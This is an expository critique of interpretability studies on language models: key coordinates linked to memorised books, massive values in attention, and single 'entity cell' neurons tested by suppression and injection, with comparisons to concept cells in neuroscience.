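Dinh and colleagues started from whole books that a model had memorised and searched the keys of its attention heads, whereas the searches in OPT, Pythia and GPT-2 looked for MLP neurons that separate one word from other text. They based their approach on the encoding specificity principle in psychology, which holds that a cue brings back a memory to the extent that it overlaps with what the person took in when the memory formed. They propose that in a language model, a book's distinctive words are the cues and the keys are the index that matches them.

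### From a memorised book to a ranking

The researchers took books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and moved a 512-token window along each one in steps of 30 tokens. They kept a passage only if the model's 40-token continuation contained every word of the book's own continuation in the right order (a ROUGE-L recall of 1). Since the two continuations are about equally long, in practice the model had to reproduce the text word for word.

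They did this with seven models, each of which had memorised a different selection of books.

| Model | Books | Passages kept | Fewest and most per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 317 | 43 and 83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7 | 2,049 | 41 and 583 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | about 2,900 | 37 and 811 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 7 | 2,051 | 38 and 743 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5 | 261 | 31 and 120 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 425 | 36 and 214 |
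| GPT-NeoX 20B | 4 | 240 | 38 and 113 |

*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* is the only book in all seven sets. The counts overstate the evidence because neighbouring windows share 482 of their 512 tokens, so a word that occurs once in a book can fall into up to 18 windows.

Next, the researchers gave text from each book to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for 20 expressions, names or entities specific to that book, preferably one or two words long. For *Alice*, the answers included "rabbit-hole", "orange marmalade", "duchess" and "mock turtle". More than half of the 20 come from the first chapter, so they are not a representative sample of the book's vocabulary.

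The memory coefficient is the average key projection of these keywords. For head $h$ in layer $l$ it is

$$m_{l,h}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\,e_j W^K_{l,h}\;\middle|\;w_j\in AT\,\right\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages, $AT$ is the book's keyword list, $e_j$ is the vector for a keyword $w_j$ in passage $i$, and $W^K_{l,h}$ is the matrix that the head uses to compute keys. The result has one number for each coordinate of the head. The researchers can then sort all the model's key coordinates (131,072 in Llama 2 7B) by these numbers, from highest to lowest. They also average the numbers to rank whole heads and layers.

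The last step combines the books. A coordinate gets 1 for a book in which it ranks first, 1/2 for a book in which it ranks second, and $1/r$ for a book in which it ranks $r$-th. Its mean reciprocal rank is the average over all the books. With ranks of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4 on five books, it scores

$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac12+1+\tfrac14}{5}=0.75$$

### One dominant coordinate in each model

In every model, one coordinate scored far above the second-highest. Dinh and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked larger units. They describe the top coordinates as responding selectively to keywords and suggest that these coordinates may serve as "context-addressable memory locations".

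The scoring method produces part of the gap, because the mean reciprocal rank measures how consistently a coordinate ranks near the top, not how far its activation exceeds the others. Suppose the top coordinate averages 12.1 on the keywords of each of the five books and the second averages 12.0. The first scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, although their activations differ by less than one percent.

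The consistency is real, but it counts against the coordinate acting as an address. In an addressable memory, different cues must lead to different locations. If one coordinate ranks first for *Alice*, *Frankenstein* and *Moby-Dick*, its response does not distinguish the three books. At most, it could mark a word as distinctive, and other coordinates would have to determine which book the word belongs to.

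### Drawing new keywords from the top units

The researchers also ran the procedure in reverse. Starting from the units that responded most to GPT-4o's keywords, they looked for the words in each book that scored highest there. The score of a word $w$ is

$$S(w)=\sum_{x}\frac{1}{N_x(w)}\sum_{j=1}^{N_x(w)}\text{score}_{x,j}(w)$$

where $x$ runs over the passages and $N_x(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in passage $x$. Each occurrence gets the sum of the key projections of its tokens. The formula averages these within a passage and then adds up the passages.

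For *Alice* in Llama 2 7B, the top 20 words included "dormouse", "caterpillar", "mushroom", "whiskers", "hastily", "timidly" and "melancholy". The researchers compared this list with one from LXT, an established method that traces a model's output back to the input tokens that contributed most. The LXT list was mainly common words such as "be", "had", "said" and "her". To a reader, the list from the keys clearly describes the book better.

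Only "alice" and "dinah" (Alice's cat) appear both in this list and in GPT-4o's, although "rabbit" partly matches GPT-4o's "white rabbit". These matches prove little, because the researchers chose the units for their response to GPT-4o's words. "Dormouse" and "caterpillar" are more informative because they were not in the original list, so the units respond to more than the words used to select them. Still, a reader would connect only about a third of the list with *Alice*, and words such as "hastily" and "timidly" would suit many Victorian novels.

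The scoring rule favors words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, which tend to be rare, because it adds up the values for each word's tokens. If a coordinate had a value of 4 on every token, a three-token word would score 12 per passage and "the" would score only 4. Adding up passages favors common words instead. "The" would occur in practically all 78 of the *Alice* passages for Llama 2 7B and score about 312, so the three-token word would have to appear in more than 26 passages to beat it. Since the final list contains no such common words, the coordinates probably respond more strongly to rarer ones, unless the researchers filtered common words out. The procedure can't pick out phrases, as Dinh and colleagues acknowledge, because it scores "white" and "rabbit" separately.

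### The missing baseline

The memory coefficient averages over keywords and subtracts nothing for other words. This matters because a coordinate can have a high average on keywords simply by being high on everything. Compare two coordinates:

| Coordinate | Mean on keywords | Mean on other words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The memory coefficient ranks A first and the difference ranks B first, but only B helps distinguish keywords from other words. A could rank first by the memory coefficient even if its AUROC, the measure used for MLP neurons, were 0.5, which is no better than chance.

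The effect on attention makes the problem worse. Suppose the query at a later token has the value 2 at both coordinates, and leave the encoding of position aside for the moment. Coordinate A then adds 24 to the match score of every earlier token. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount $c$ to all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+c}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

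The coordinate with the highest memory coefficient would not affect which words receive attention. Coordinate B adds 6 to the scores of keywords only. In a head with 128 coordinates, the model divides scores by $\sqrt{128}$, so a keyword's weight relative to any non-keyword rises by a factor of $e^{6/\sqrt{128}}$, or about 1.7.

Engineers who compress the cache rely on this property of softmax. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) computes an average key for each head once, from eight prompts, and subtracts it from every key before storing the key. This leaves attention unchanged and makes the keys easier to store with few bits, because it removes their constant part. The memory coefficient lacks this baseline, the average over ordinary tokens. Some large values that depend on the token remain after the subtraction, and the search for keyword detectors should focus on those.

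Rotary position encoding complicates this, because a constant key coordinate then adds a different amount to near and distant tokens. How much this matters depends on how fast the coordinate's pair turns. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives figures for a typical setup with Llama 3's settings. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. Over the 512 tokens of a book passage, the slowest pair turns by less than a tenth of a degree, so a constant value there adds practically the same amount to every token and has almost no effect.

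Another weakness of the formula is that rotating a pair of key coordinates and the matching query pair together changes the coefficient but not the head's behavior. For example, turning a key pair with the values (3, 4) by 180 degrees gives (−3, −4), so the average of the two values changes from 3.5 to −3.5. Averaging over all of a head's coordinates doesn't remove the problem, so the ranking of heads is affected too. A ranking based on the length of each pair, which is 5 in both cases, would at least stay the same under the rotation.

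### Massive values

Some key coordinates do behave much like A. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, studied the unusually large entries in queries and keys. For each head $h$ and coordinate $d$, they square the coordinate's value at every token of the input, add up the squares and take the square root. The result, $M_{h,d}$, measures how large the coordinate is over the whole input. It counts as a massive value if it is more than five times the average over the head's $D$ coordinates:

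$$M_{h,d}>5\cdot\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D}M_{h,d'}$$

If 127 of a head's 128 coordinates measure 10, the remaining one would have to exceed about 52 to meet the definition. This definition does not depend on which words are in the input.

Massive values occur at much the same dimensions in different heads, although each head has its own query weights and usually its own key weights. They appear in queries and keys from the first layer onwards, but not in value vectors. They form two clusters, one in each half of a head's coordinates. This fits the way these models apply rotary encoding, which pairs a coordinate in the first half with one in the second. Jin and colleagues found the pattern in models with rotary encoding, including Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-NeoX, but not in GPT-2, OPT or Jamba, which don't use it.

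They conclude that rotary encoding causes massive values and that these values concentrate in the slowly turning pairs. The models they compared also differ in many other ways, so the association is better established than the cause. The pattern looks much the same before and after the model applies the rotation, so it must come from what the model learned while training with rotary encoding, not from the rotation itself. All seven models in the book experiments use rotary encoding.

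Two other studies use similar terms for something else. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of very large entries in the residual stream, some of them 100,000 times larger than others. These entries stay nearly constant whatever the input and act as fixed offsets. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces them to one layer and calls them "massive values" in its subtitle. They can influence keys but are not key coordinates themselves.

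### What a model loses without its massive values

Jin and colleagues tested what massive values do by replacing the largest coordinate of each head's query and key at each token with an average value. They did this while the model read the prompt, but not while it wrote its answer. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the replacement.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
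|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passkey in filler text | 100 → 0 to 2 | 100 → 0 to 9 | 100 → 0 to 9 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 81 → 15 | 77 → 4 | 87 → 16 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 95 → 2 | 95 → 11 | 97 → 7 |
| Whether a city is in a given country | 100 → 76 | 99 → 88 | 98 → 82 |

Questions about sport, art, technology and celebrities gave results like those for cities, with losses of 9 to 30 percentage points. Using zero or the minimum as the replacement value made little difference.

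The researchers also tested what happens when the two kinds of knowledge conflict. They told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Unmodified models were right about half the time. Models without their massive values did better, apparently because they no longer took in the false statement and relied on what they had learned in training. The researchers conclude that massive values matter mainly for understanding earlier context and much less for recalling knowledge from the weights.

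The contrast is large, but the film review results suggest that part of it has another cause. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would be right about half the time, so accuracies of 2 to 11 percent suggest that the models had often stopped giving usable answers. Llama 3 8B's text for this task became highly repetitive, and its share of distinct word pairs fell from about 0.9 to 0.1. A damaged model may still manage a short factual answer when it can no longer work through a mathematics problem, regardless of which store the information comes from. The losses on cities are also larger than they look. If guessing gives 50 percent, Gemma's fall from 99.7 to 76.4 percent removed nearly half of its advantage over chance.

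The control experiment is also weak. The researchers replaced small coordinates with the average and saw accuracy change by less than three points. But this alters a vector far less than replacing its largest entry does. A fairer control would change other coordinates by the same amount. The experiment also removed massive values from every head and layer at once, so it doesn't show what any one key coordinate does.

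If a massive value were the same at every token and sat in a slowly turning pair, removing it should do nothing, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) offers a likely explanation of why a nearly constant value can still matter. In one head of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, the keys at a slow pair were large and pointed in similar directions for almost all of more than 800 tokens. The two exceptions were an end-of-text marker and the first line break, which drew much of the head's attention. Tokens like these, which receive attention regardless of their meaning, are called attention sinks. A coordinate that barely varies across ordinary words can therefore matter a great deal, because it separates one or two meaningless tokens from the rest.

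This account differs from Jin and colleagues' account, in which the slow pairs mainly carry meaning. Jonasson shows step by step how one of these pairs affects attention, but covers only one head in detail. On either account, finding that a coordinate is large on a book's keywords would not show that it responds specifically to keywords.

### How constant the large coordinates are

Nobody appears to have checked whether Dinh and colleagues' dominant coordinates are massive values. There are good reasons to suspect they are, mostly from work on compressing keys.

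The most direct evidence comes from Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the book experiments. Jonasson averaged its keys, before the rotation, over all positions in a text and measured the length of each pair of coordinates. Of 65,536 pairs, 1,242 had an average length above 6 and 180 had one above 12. Pairs that turn too slowly to complete a circle within the model's context make up 28 percent of all pairs, but 95 percent of those above 6 and all of those above 12. Because the averages cover all positions, the pairs with high averages are large on ordinary text. A coordinate in one of them could rank first for book after book, which is the result the reciprocal ranks show, without responding to keywords at all.

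In some models, the large value comes from a fixed number in the weights. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in the first layer of Qwen3 8B. Coordinate 51 of the key starts out near 1, an ordinary value. The model then normalises the key and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. This factor is moderate for most coordinates but about 34 for coordinate 51, whose value ends up near 155. The factor is the same for every token and every head, so the coordinate is large for "the" as well as for "dormouse", though its exact value varies with the input.

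The earlier Qwen models get the same result by adding a constant to each key coordinate. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found constants as large as 402 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen, storing the keys with four bits per number after adding the constants cut the average benchmark score from 63 to 8. Storing them before adding the constants cut it only to 62. The study did not cover the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Dinh and colleagues used. For that model, the ranking may depend on whether the software includes any added constants. The published formula multiplies by the key matrix and omits them, but a program that records the key layer's output would include them.

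Llama 3.1 8B, which is also in the book experiments, is a less clear case. Dong and colleagues found that its largest key value in any layer was 4.8 times the 99th percentile, compared with about 14 times in Qwen3 8B, and no single layer stood out. Even so, mostly the same coordinates were largest regardless of the text. The researchers took the top 5 percent of first-layer coordinates for each of eight prompts, which included code, mathematics, dialogue and stories. On average, two prompts shared about four fifths of their top coordinates, compared with one in twenty expected by chance. Ranking coordinates by size should therefore give similar results for most books and most other text.

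The dominant coordinates may still be sensitive to keywords. A coordinate could have a value of 12 on ordinary words and 15 on keywords, which would make it both a massive value and a modest keyword detector. The extracted word lists suggest that some of the top units at least respond more strongly to rarer words.

### A control that would settle it

One easy part of the check would be to run ordinary text through each of the seven models, apply the definition of massive values, and see whether the dominant coordinate passes the threshold and belongs to a slow pair. Ideally, the text would include news, code, and books that the model has not memorised. *VAR-Q* (2026) ran a similar test on models that generate images and video. It took the top 1 percent of coordinates for one prompt and counted how many stayed in the top 1 percent for all ten prompts. The share was 53 to 62 percent for keys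 and 7 to 14 percent for values. The study concluded that large key coordinates come mainly from the model and large value coordinates mainly from the input. If a dominant coordinate from the book experiments also ranked highest for code and news, its rank would not be evidence about books.

To test whether the coordinate also detects keywords, the researcher would need to compare each keyword with a baseline word from the same passage that has the same number of tokens and a similar frequency in general text. They would then rank all coordinates again, either by the difference in their response to the two groups or by how well they separate the groups on fresh passages. Without this matching, a coordinate that responds to any rare word, or any word split into several tokens, would look like one that responds to the book.

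Even a clear difference between keywords and ordinary words would not link the coordinate to memory, because Dinh and colleagues computed the coefficient only on passages that the model could reproduce. A further test could compare the coordinate's value on the same word, such as "alice", in passages of *Alice* that the model continues exactly and in passages where it fails. If the value is 15 in both and 12 on ordinary words, the coordinate responds to the name whether or not the model can continue the passage. A higher value in the passages that the model reproduces would be the first sign of a link to memorised text. A novel published after the model's training could help to test the word lists in the same way. If the top units picked out its characters' names just as well, the lists would reflect distinctive words in general.

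The replacement value also matters in an experiment that changes the coordinate. Dinh and colleagues set the keys of keywords to zero to test how suppression affects recall. If a coordinate is 12 on nearly every word, setting it to zero at the keywords makes them differ from the other words by 12, and attention may shift even though the coordinate carried no information about them. Replacing the value at each keyword with the average for ordinary words would remove only what is special about the keyword. If recall then stayed the same, it did not depend on the coordinate's response to keywords.

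## Ranking neurons by consistent response to a name, then suppressing and activating them

Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells, the MLP neurons that respond most consistently to a name regardless of what the sentence asks about it. They then changed those neurons' activations to see how the model's answers changed. They used the names of 200 well-known people, places, organisations and works from PopQA, a set of questions built from the Wikidata database. Barack Obama's cell in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is neuron 10,941 in layer 2, counting from layer 0.

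Dai and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons by rewording one fact in several ways. The entity-cell search keeps the name the same and varies the fact, so it should find neurons tied to the person rather than to a particular fact, such as their spouse or birthplace.

### The stability score

The search uses short prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". At the last token of the name, the researchers record every neuron's activation $a$. Some neurons run high on all text, so each reading needs a baseline. The researchers took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each neuron over 399 generic prompts and computed

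$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A neuron that averages 0.5 on the generic prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and reads 2.5 at "Obama", gets a normalised reading of 10. The stability score combines the readings from all prompts about one name:

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Both formulas add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Squaring the mean lets strongly negative activations count as much as positive ones, which suits a gated model like Qwen. The neuron with the highest score becomes the entity cell.

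The researchers wrote 100 templates but used only two prompts per name. With two readings, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, and a small gap can outweigh a weak response:

| Neuron | Readings | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 and 4.02 | 4.01 | 0.01 | about 1,600 |
| B | 18 and 22 | 20 | 2 | 200 |

Neuron B responds five times as strongly as neuron A, but A's score is eight times as high. A third prompt could easily reverse the order. If its readings were 3.50 for A and 20 for B, their scores would be about 61 and 245. Qwen2.5-7B has around 530,000 MLP neurons, so some will give two almost equal readings by chance.

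The score also doesn't compare a neuron's response across names. The baseline readings come from the last token of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in", where that token is "in", so a neuron that responded to every famous name would score as well as one that responded only to Obama. The 200 names have 197 different cells, which rules out one such neuron winning for every name. This is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because neurons picked at random would rarely overlap either. Nearly all the cells are in the first six layers, which contain about 114,000 neurons, and picking one of these at random for each name would give an expected 0.18 pairs of names sharing a cell. Finding out how many other words activate the Obama cell would require running the model on millions of tokens of ordinary text, as Voita and colleagues did for OPT.

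### Why the winners are in the early layers

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of the entity cells are in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions are the cells for *Power* and *Saw*, in layers 22 and 27. Yona and colleagues take the concentration in early layers as a sign that the model works out early who or what a name refers to, and they stress that the search covered all layers equally.

The score probably still favours early layers. At the last token of "Barack Obama", the embedding is identical in both prompts, and the first few attention layers have probably brought in little from "origin" or "role". Early neurons therefore respond consistently almost automatically. A neuron in layer 12 could respond very strongly to Obama and still rank lower because its response also depends on the question. This bias can't fully explain the early-layer pattern, since the top neurons in four other model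 families were more spread out and deeper. Running the search on made-up names would show how much of the pattern comes from the score. If invented people also had high-scoring neurons in layers 0 to 5, the location would have little to do with what the model knows.

### Suppression with a negative multiplier

The researchers suppress a neuron by multiplying its activation by $\alpha$ at every token, lowering $\alpha$ in steps from 1 to −3. They measure recall by the log-probability of the right answers, scaled so that the unmodified model scores 1, with unfamiliar names as the baseline. At $\alpha=-3$, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently.

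Across all 200 names, 131 cells passed an automated version of this test, including 26 of 48 for people and 56 of 82 for places. The test required a substantial loss for the target name without a general breakdown, and it also took into account whether the cell was in an early layer. The cells for some famous names failed, including those for George Washington, California and Italy.

A negative multiplier cannot establish Yona and colleagues' conclusion that the cells are necessary for recall. Setting a cell's activation to zero removes its contribution, but multiplying it by −3 also writes the opposite signal at three times the strength. If 10 units of signal identify Obama in the residual stream, 3 from the cell and 7 from other neurons, then setting the cell to zero leaves 7 units, which may be enough for recall. With a multiplier of −3, the total is 7 − 9 = −2, and the model fails to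 recall Obama even if it could have done so without the cell. A test of necessity would set the activation to zero or to the cell's average on other names.

Trump's score may also be near perfect simply because the Obama cell barely activates at "Trump", so multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing. The comparison confirms that the cell responds to one name and not the other, which the stability score doesn't measure, but it doesn't show whether the signal itself is specific to Obama. Testing that would require writing the same opposing vector at "Trump" and checking whether the model can still recall facts about Trump. Michelle Obama would be another good control, because a neuron that responds to the surname would affect recall about both her and Barack Obama.

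An activation with the wrong sign and three times the usual size may also never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push a model's internal vectors outside their natural range. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers' computations. But in small constructed networks, the unnatural vectors activated otherwise dormant pathways, and the output matched the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

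### Injection from an average starting point

For injection, the researchers replace the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the token X, they put in the average vector for all the entities and then set the cell's activation to

$$m+\alpha(v-m)$$

where $m$ is the cell's average over entities and $v$ is its value when the prompt contains the right name. If the average is 1 and the value for Obama is 5, then $\alpha=1$ gives the natural value of 5 and $\alpha=200$ gives 801. The researchers tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each name.

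They tested the 131 cells that had passed suppression, with two questions each. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the real name in the prompt, the model got 109 of the 262 questions right, and the main comparison uses only these:

| What the researchers put at X | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average entity vector alone | 1.8% |
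| Average vector and the right cell | 63.3% |
| Average vector and another name's cell | 1.8% |

Using the top five cells instead of one hardly helped. Of 79 names, 41 passed with a single cell and 42 with several.

This is the strongest result in the study. The wrong-cell control shows that an arbitrary push to the average vector does not produce the right answer. Choosing the best of nine strengths inflates the success rate, but probably not enough to explain it. If the wrong cell's 1.8 percent came from a single strength, at least one of nine independent tries would succeed by chance about 15 percent of the time, far below 63 percent. If the wrong cell also had its best strength chosen, selection explains even less of the gap.

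The strengths are a bigger concern. At 200 times the normal difference, a neuron that usually contributes little to identifying Obama could dominate the stream. The result would show that its output vector points towards Obama, but not that the model relies on it at ordinary strength. Even if the neuron's own value is natural, its combination with the other neurons' values may not be. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates between natural vectors eventually produces unnatural ones, unless the natural vectors fill a box aligned with the axes. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside it. Yona and colleagues call a test at one fixed strength an important next step. A test at $\alpha=1$ would be the most informative, because it leaves the neuron at its natural value.

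The average vector also contributes, because it already marks X as some sort of well-known entity and the neuron only has to specify which one. The study describes the intervention as moving within the space of entities, not reconstructing an entity from one neuron.

Scoring only the first token can count wrong answers as correct, since "New" would match both New York and New Jersey. The neuron might also promote words associated with a name regardless of the question. If the Obama neuron promoted "Michelle" in general, the model could answer the spouse question correctly without retrieving anything. Looking for "Michelle" among the top five answers to a question about Obama's birthplace would test this.

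They also tested only the neurons their score ranked highest, so a different neuron might matter more. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), which studies how models find details such as a hostname's IP address, ranked neurons by correlation and also ran a causal intervention. The two methods picked the same neuron in only one of five models.

### A word or an identity

The best evidence that entity cells respond to more than spelling comes from changing how the name is written. For most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", the search still found neuron 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and its expanded form also shared a cell, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts. A neuron that detected only the token "Paris" would not respond to the city's name in Chinese characters. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells provide access to the entity's identity.

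Their list of all 200 cells complicates this. Four pairs of names end in the same word, and three of these pairs share a cell:

| Names | Cell (layer, neuron) | Passed suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Troy, Helen of Troy | 2, 17,460 for both | Troy only |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | 2, 10,473 for both | Both |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | 1, 7,726 for both | Both |
| Mexico, New Mexico | 1, 977 and 4, 10,866 | New Mexico only |

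No other names in the list share a neuron. Random draws would produce 0.18 shared pairs on average, so three pairs in which both names end in the same word are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Japan and the Empire of Japan are so similar in meaning that a neuron for the country might reasonably respond to both. But Helen of Troy is a person and Troy is a city, and a football club is a different thing from the city it plays in. A neuron that represented identity should respond differently to the two names in each of these pairs.

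The suppression results for Troy fit a neuron that responds to the word. The same neuron is the most stable one for both "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", but suppressing it damages recall only for the city. It apparently responds to "Troy" at the end of "Helen of Troy", while the facts about Helen depend on something else. Conversely, "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" refer to the same figure but end in different words, and their most stable neurons differ.

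Sixteen of the 200 cells are in layer 0, and none of them passed the suppression check. Many belong to names that end in an ordinary word or a short fragment, such as "Doctor Who", "Inside Out" and "Washington, D.C." The search uses activations at the last token, so for "Doctor Who" it may have found a neuron for the word "Who" rather than for the show.

The two sets of results are compatible if the neurons respond to a word in an abstract form, across spellings and languages, but not always to who or what it refers to in context. Translations cannot show which of the two a neuron responds to, because "Paris" in any script is both the same word and the same city. The FBI case is better evidence that neurons respond to the referent, since the acronym and the full name have no word in common. However, the two forms appear together in many articles, so the model could have learned to treat them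 as variants of one term.

Cells in later layers may be able to respond to more specific names, though the evidence is only one pair, Mexico and New Mexico. The cell for Mexico is in layer 1 and the one for New Mexico is in layer 4, by which time attention has had more chances to bring "New" to the last token. Helen's cell is in layer 2, perhaps too early for the model to have combined "Helen of" with "Troy".

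Two kinds of prompt would help to show whether a neuron represents a word or an identity. The first uses the same name for someone or something else, such as Paris Hilton or the Paris of Greek myth. The second replaces the name with a description, such as "the 44th US president" for Obama. An identity neuron should respond only to the second kind, and suppressing it should erase the same facts whether the prompt uses the name or the description. The published tests with other spellings and languages covered only a few names and checked only whether the same neuron ranked first.

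### Weaker results in six other models

The researchers repeated the search in six more models. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same entity cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 names, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. This shows that the cells survive further training, but it is not an independent replication because the two models share most of their training.

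Qwen3-8B also has most of its cells in early layers, but the effects are less convincing. The researchers removed cells that failed the suppression test and names that the model could not answer questions about, which left 42 names. The comparison of Obama with Trump was too noisy, so they reported London with Paris as the control, which showed a clearer separation. This control is weak evidence because they chose the pair after seeing the results.

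In the other four families, far fewer cells passed:

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, passed injection | Same cell for other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 cells that passed suppression also passed this version of the injection test, which uses up to five cells per name. The test requires the right answer to reach at least 30 percent of the probability it has when the real name is present, and to beat both controls.

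OLMo has the best injection results of the four models, but suppressing one of its neurons also reduced recall for the control name. In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the 200 names have a neuron that passes both tests. Any ranking produces a top neuron, so finding one in every model means little. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the differences between models. The evidence that single neurons control recall of a name comes mainly from one base model and its close relative.

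### Stored facts or access to them

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the Obama cell probably does not hold the facts about Obama. It adds the same output vector to the residual stream whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace. The two questions have different answers, so something else in the model must combine the vector with the question.

The vector may still contain the facts themselves. Its 3,584 numbers are enough to hold the sum of a direction for "Michelle", another for "Hawaii" and many more. Attention heads in later layers could then pick out whichever one answers the question. The layers between the cell and those heads would have little to add at the name, whereas they would have to supply the facts if the cell only identifies Obama.

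Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process a name, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they copied the residual stream at "Merkel" after a given layer into all later layers, which stopped the model from processing the name further. The earliest layer after which they could do this and still get the right answer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3. To see which of the remaining layers the answer depended on, they then replaced the activations in some of them with those from a prompt about Bill Gates. The shortest routes they found through the layers that still produced the right answer averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the embedding as a step.

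A fact therefore usually needs several layers of processing before the model can use it, which is hard to reconcile with storage in one neuron's output. However, the test was done on whole layers and did not include Qwen2.5-7B, where the entity cells have their strongest effects.

Hochman and colleagues also found a second working route for about 80 percent of the facts. These second routes were longer and ended deeper in the network, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen3. The researchers are unsure whether models normally use them. If they do, silencing an entity cell might leave recall intact because the model can use another route, which makes the missing zero-activation result even more important.

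Recall does not generally seem to require a clear stage in which the cell identifies the person before later layers look up the facts. Hochman and colleagues took the stream from each step of a route and inserted it into a different prompt to see whether the model could write out the full name. It could for only 12.9 percent of the main routes in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen3, though the method may miss identities stored in another form.

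The neuron may also be one of many that contribute to an identity. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that five models hold information about entities in a small number of directions in their early layers. If names are positions in such a shared space, many neurons could help move the residual stream towards Obama's position, and injecting any one of them strongly enough might be enough to reach it. This would explain why injection can work without the model depending on a single neuron. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for relations between entities, with several neurons contributing to each fact and none encoding a whole fact alone.

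Yona and colleagues came close to rewriting the cell's output in one case study, where they tried to change the name the model gives for Obama's wife. They added a separate vector to the stream at the cell's layer and adjusted it until the model gave a different name, while penalising changes to six other facts, such as Obama's party and birthplace. This method can change any of the 3,584 numbers in the stream, whereas the cell can only add more or less of one fixed vector. It therefore tests whether the layer is a good place to intervene, not what the cell contains. The six facts are also a poor measure of side effects, because the optimisation was designed to preserve them.

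The results suggest that the neurons give access to facts more than they suggest that the neurons store them. In discussing the mechanism, Yona and colleagues also describe the neurons as access points to facts distributed elsewhere.

### Grandmother cells and concept cells

The term "entity cell" is modelled on the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the 1960s, when Lettvin proposed it and Konorski independently suggested similar "gnostic" cells.

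Neuroscientists later found neurons that seemed to fit. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which lets researchers record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, patients typically see about 100 pictures, six times each. One neuron responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks. Some of these neurons, now called concept cells, also respond to a person's written or spoken name.

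From the share of neurons that respond in such sessions, researchers estimated that up to a million of the region's billion or so neurons respond to a given concept, and that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 concepts, so there is not one neuron per person. Both figures are upper limits, partly because the pictures showed people and places that mattered to the patients. Nobody has published a similar estimate for entity cells in language models, though it would be much easier to obtain because researchers can record every neuron on as much text as they like.

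Whether concept cells count as grandmother cells depends partly on definition. *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that they do not, because a small group of neurons represents each concept and the same neurons also respond to related ones. A published commentary on the paper replies that a neuron whose activity has meaning by itself cannot be part of a group code, so the two kinds of cell are the same. Entity cells don't settle the question for language models, because injection shows that one neuron can be enough to steer the answer but not how many neurons normally take part.

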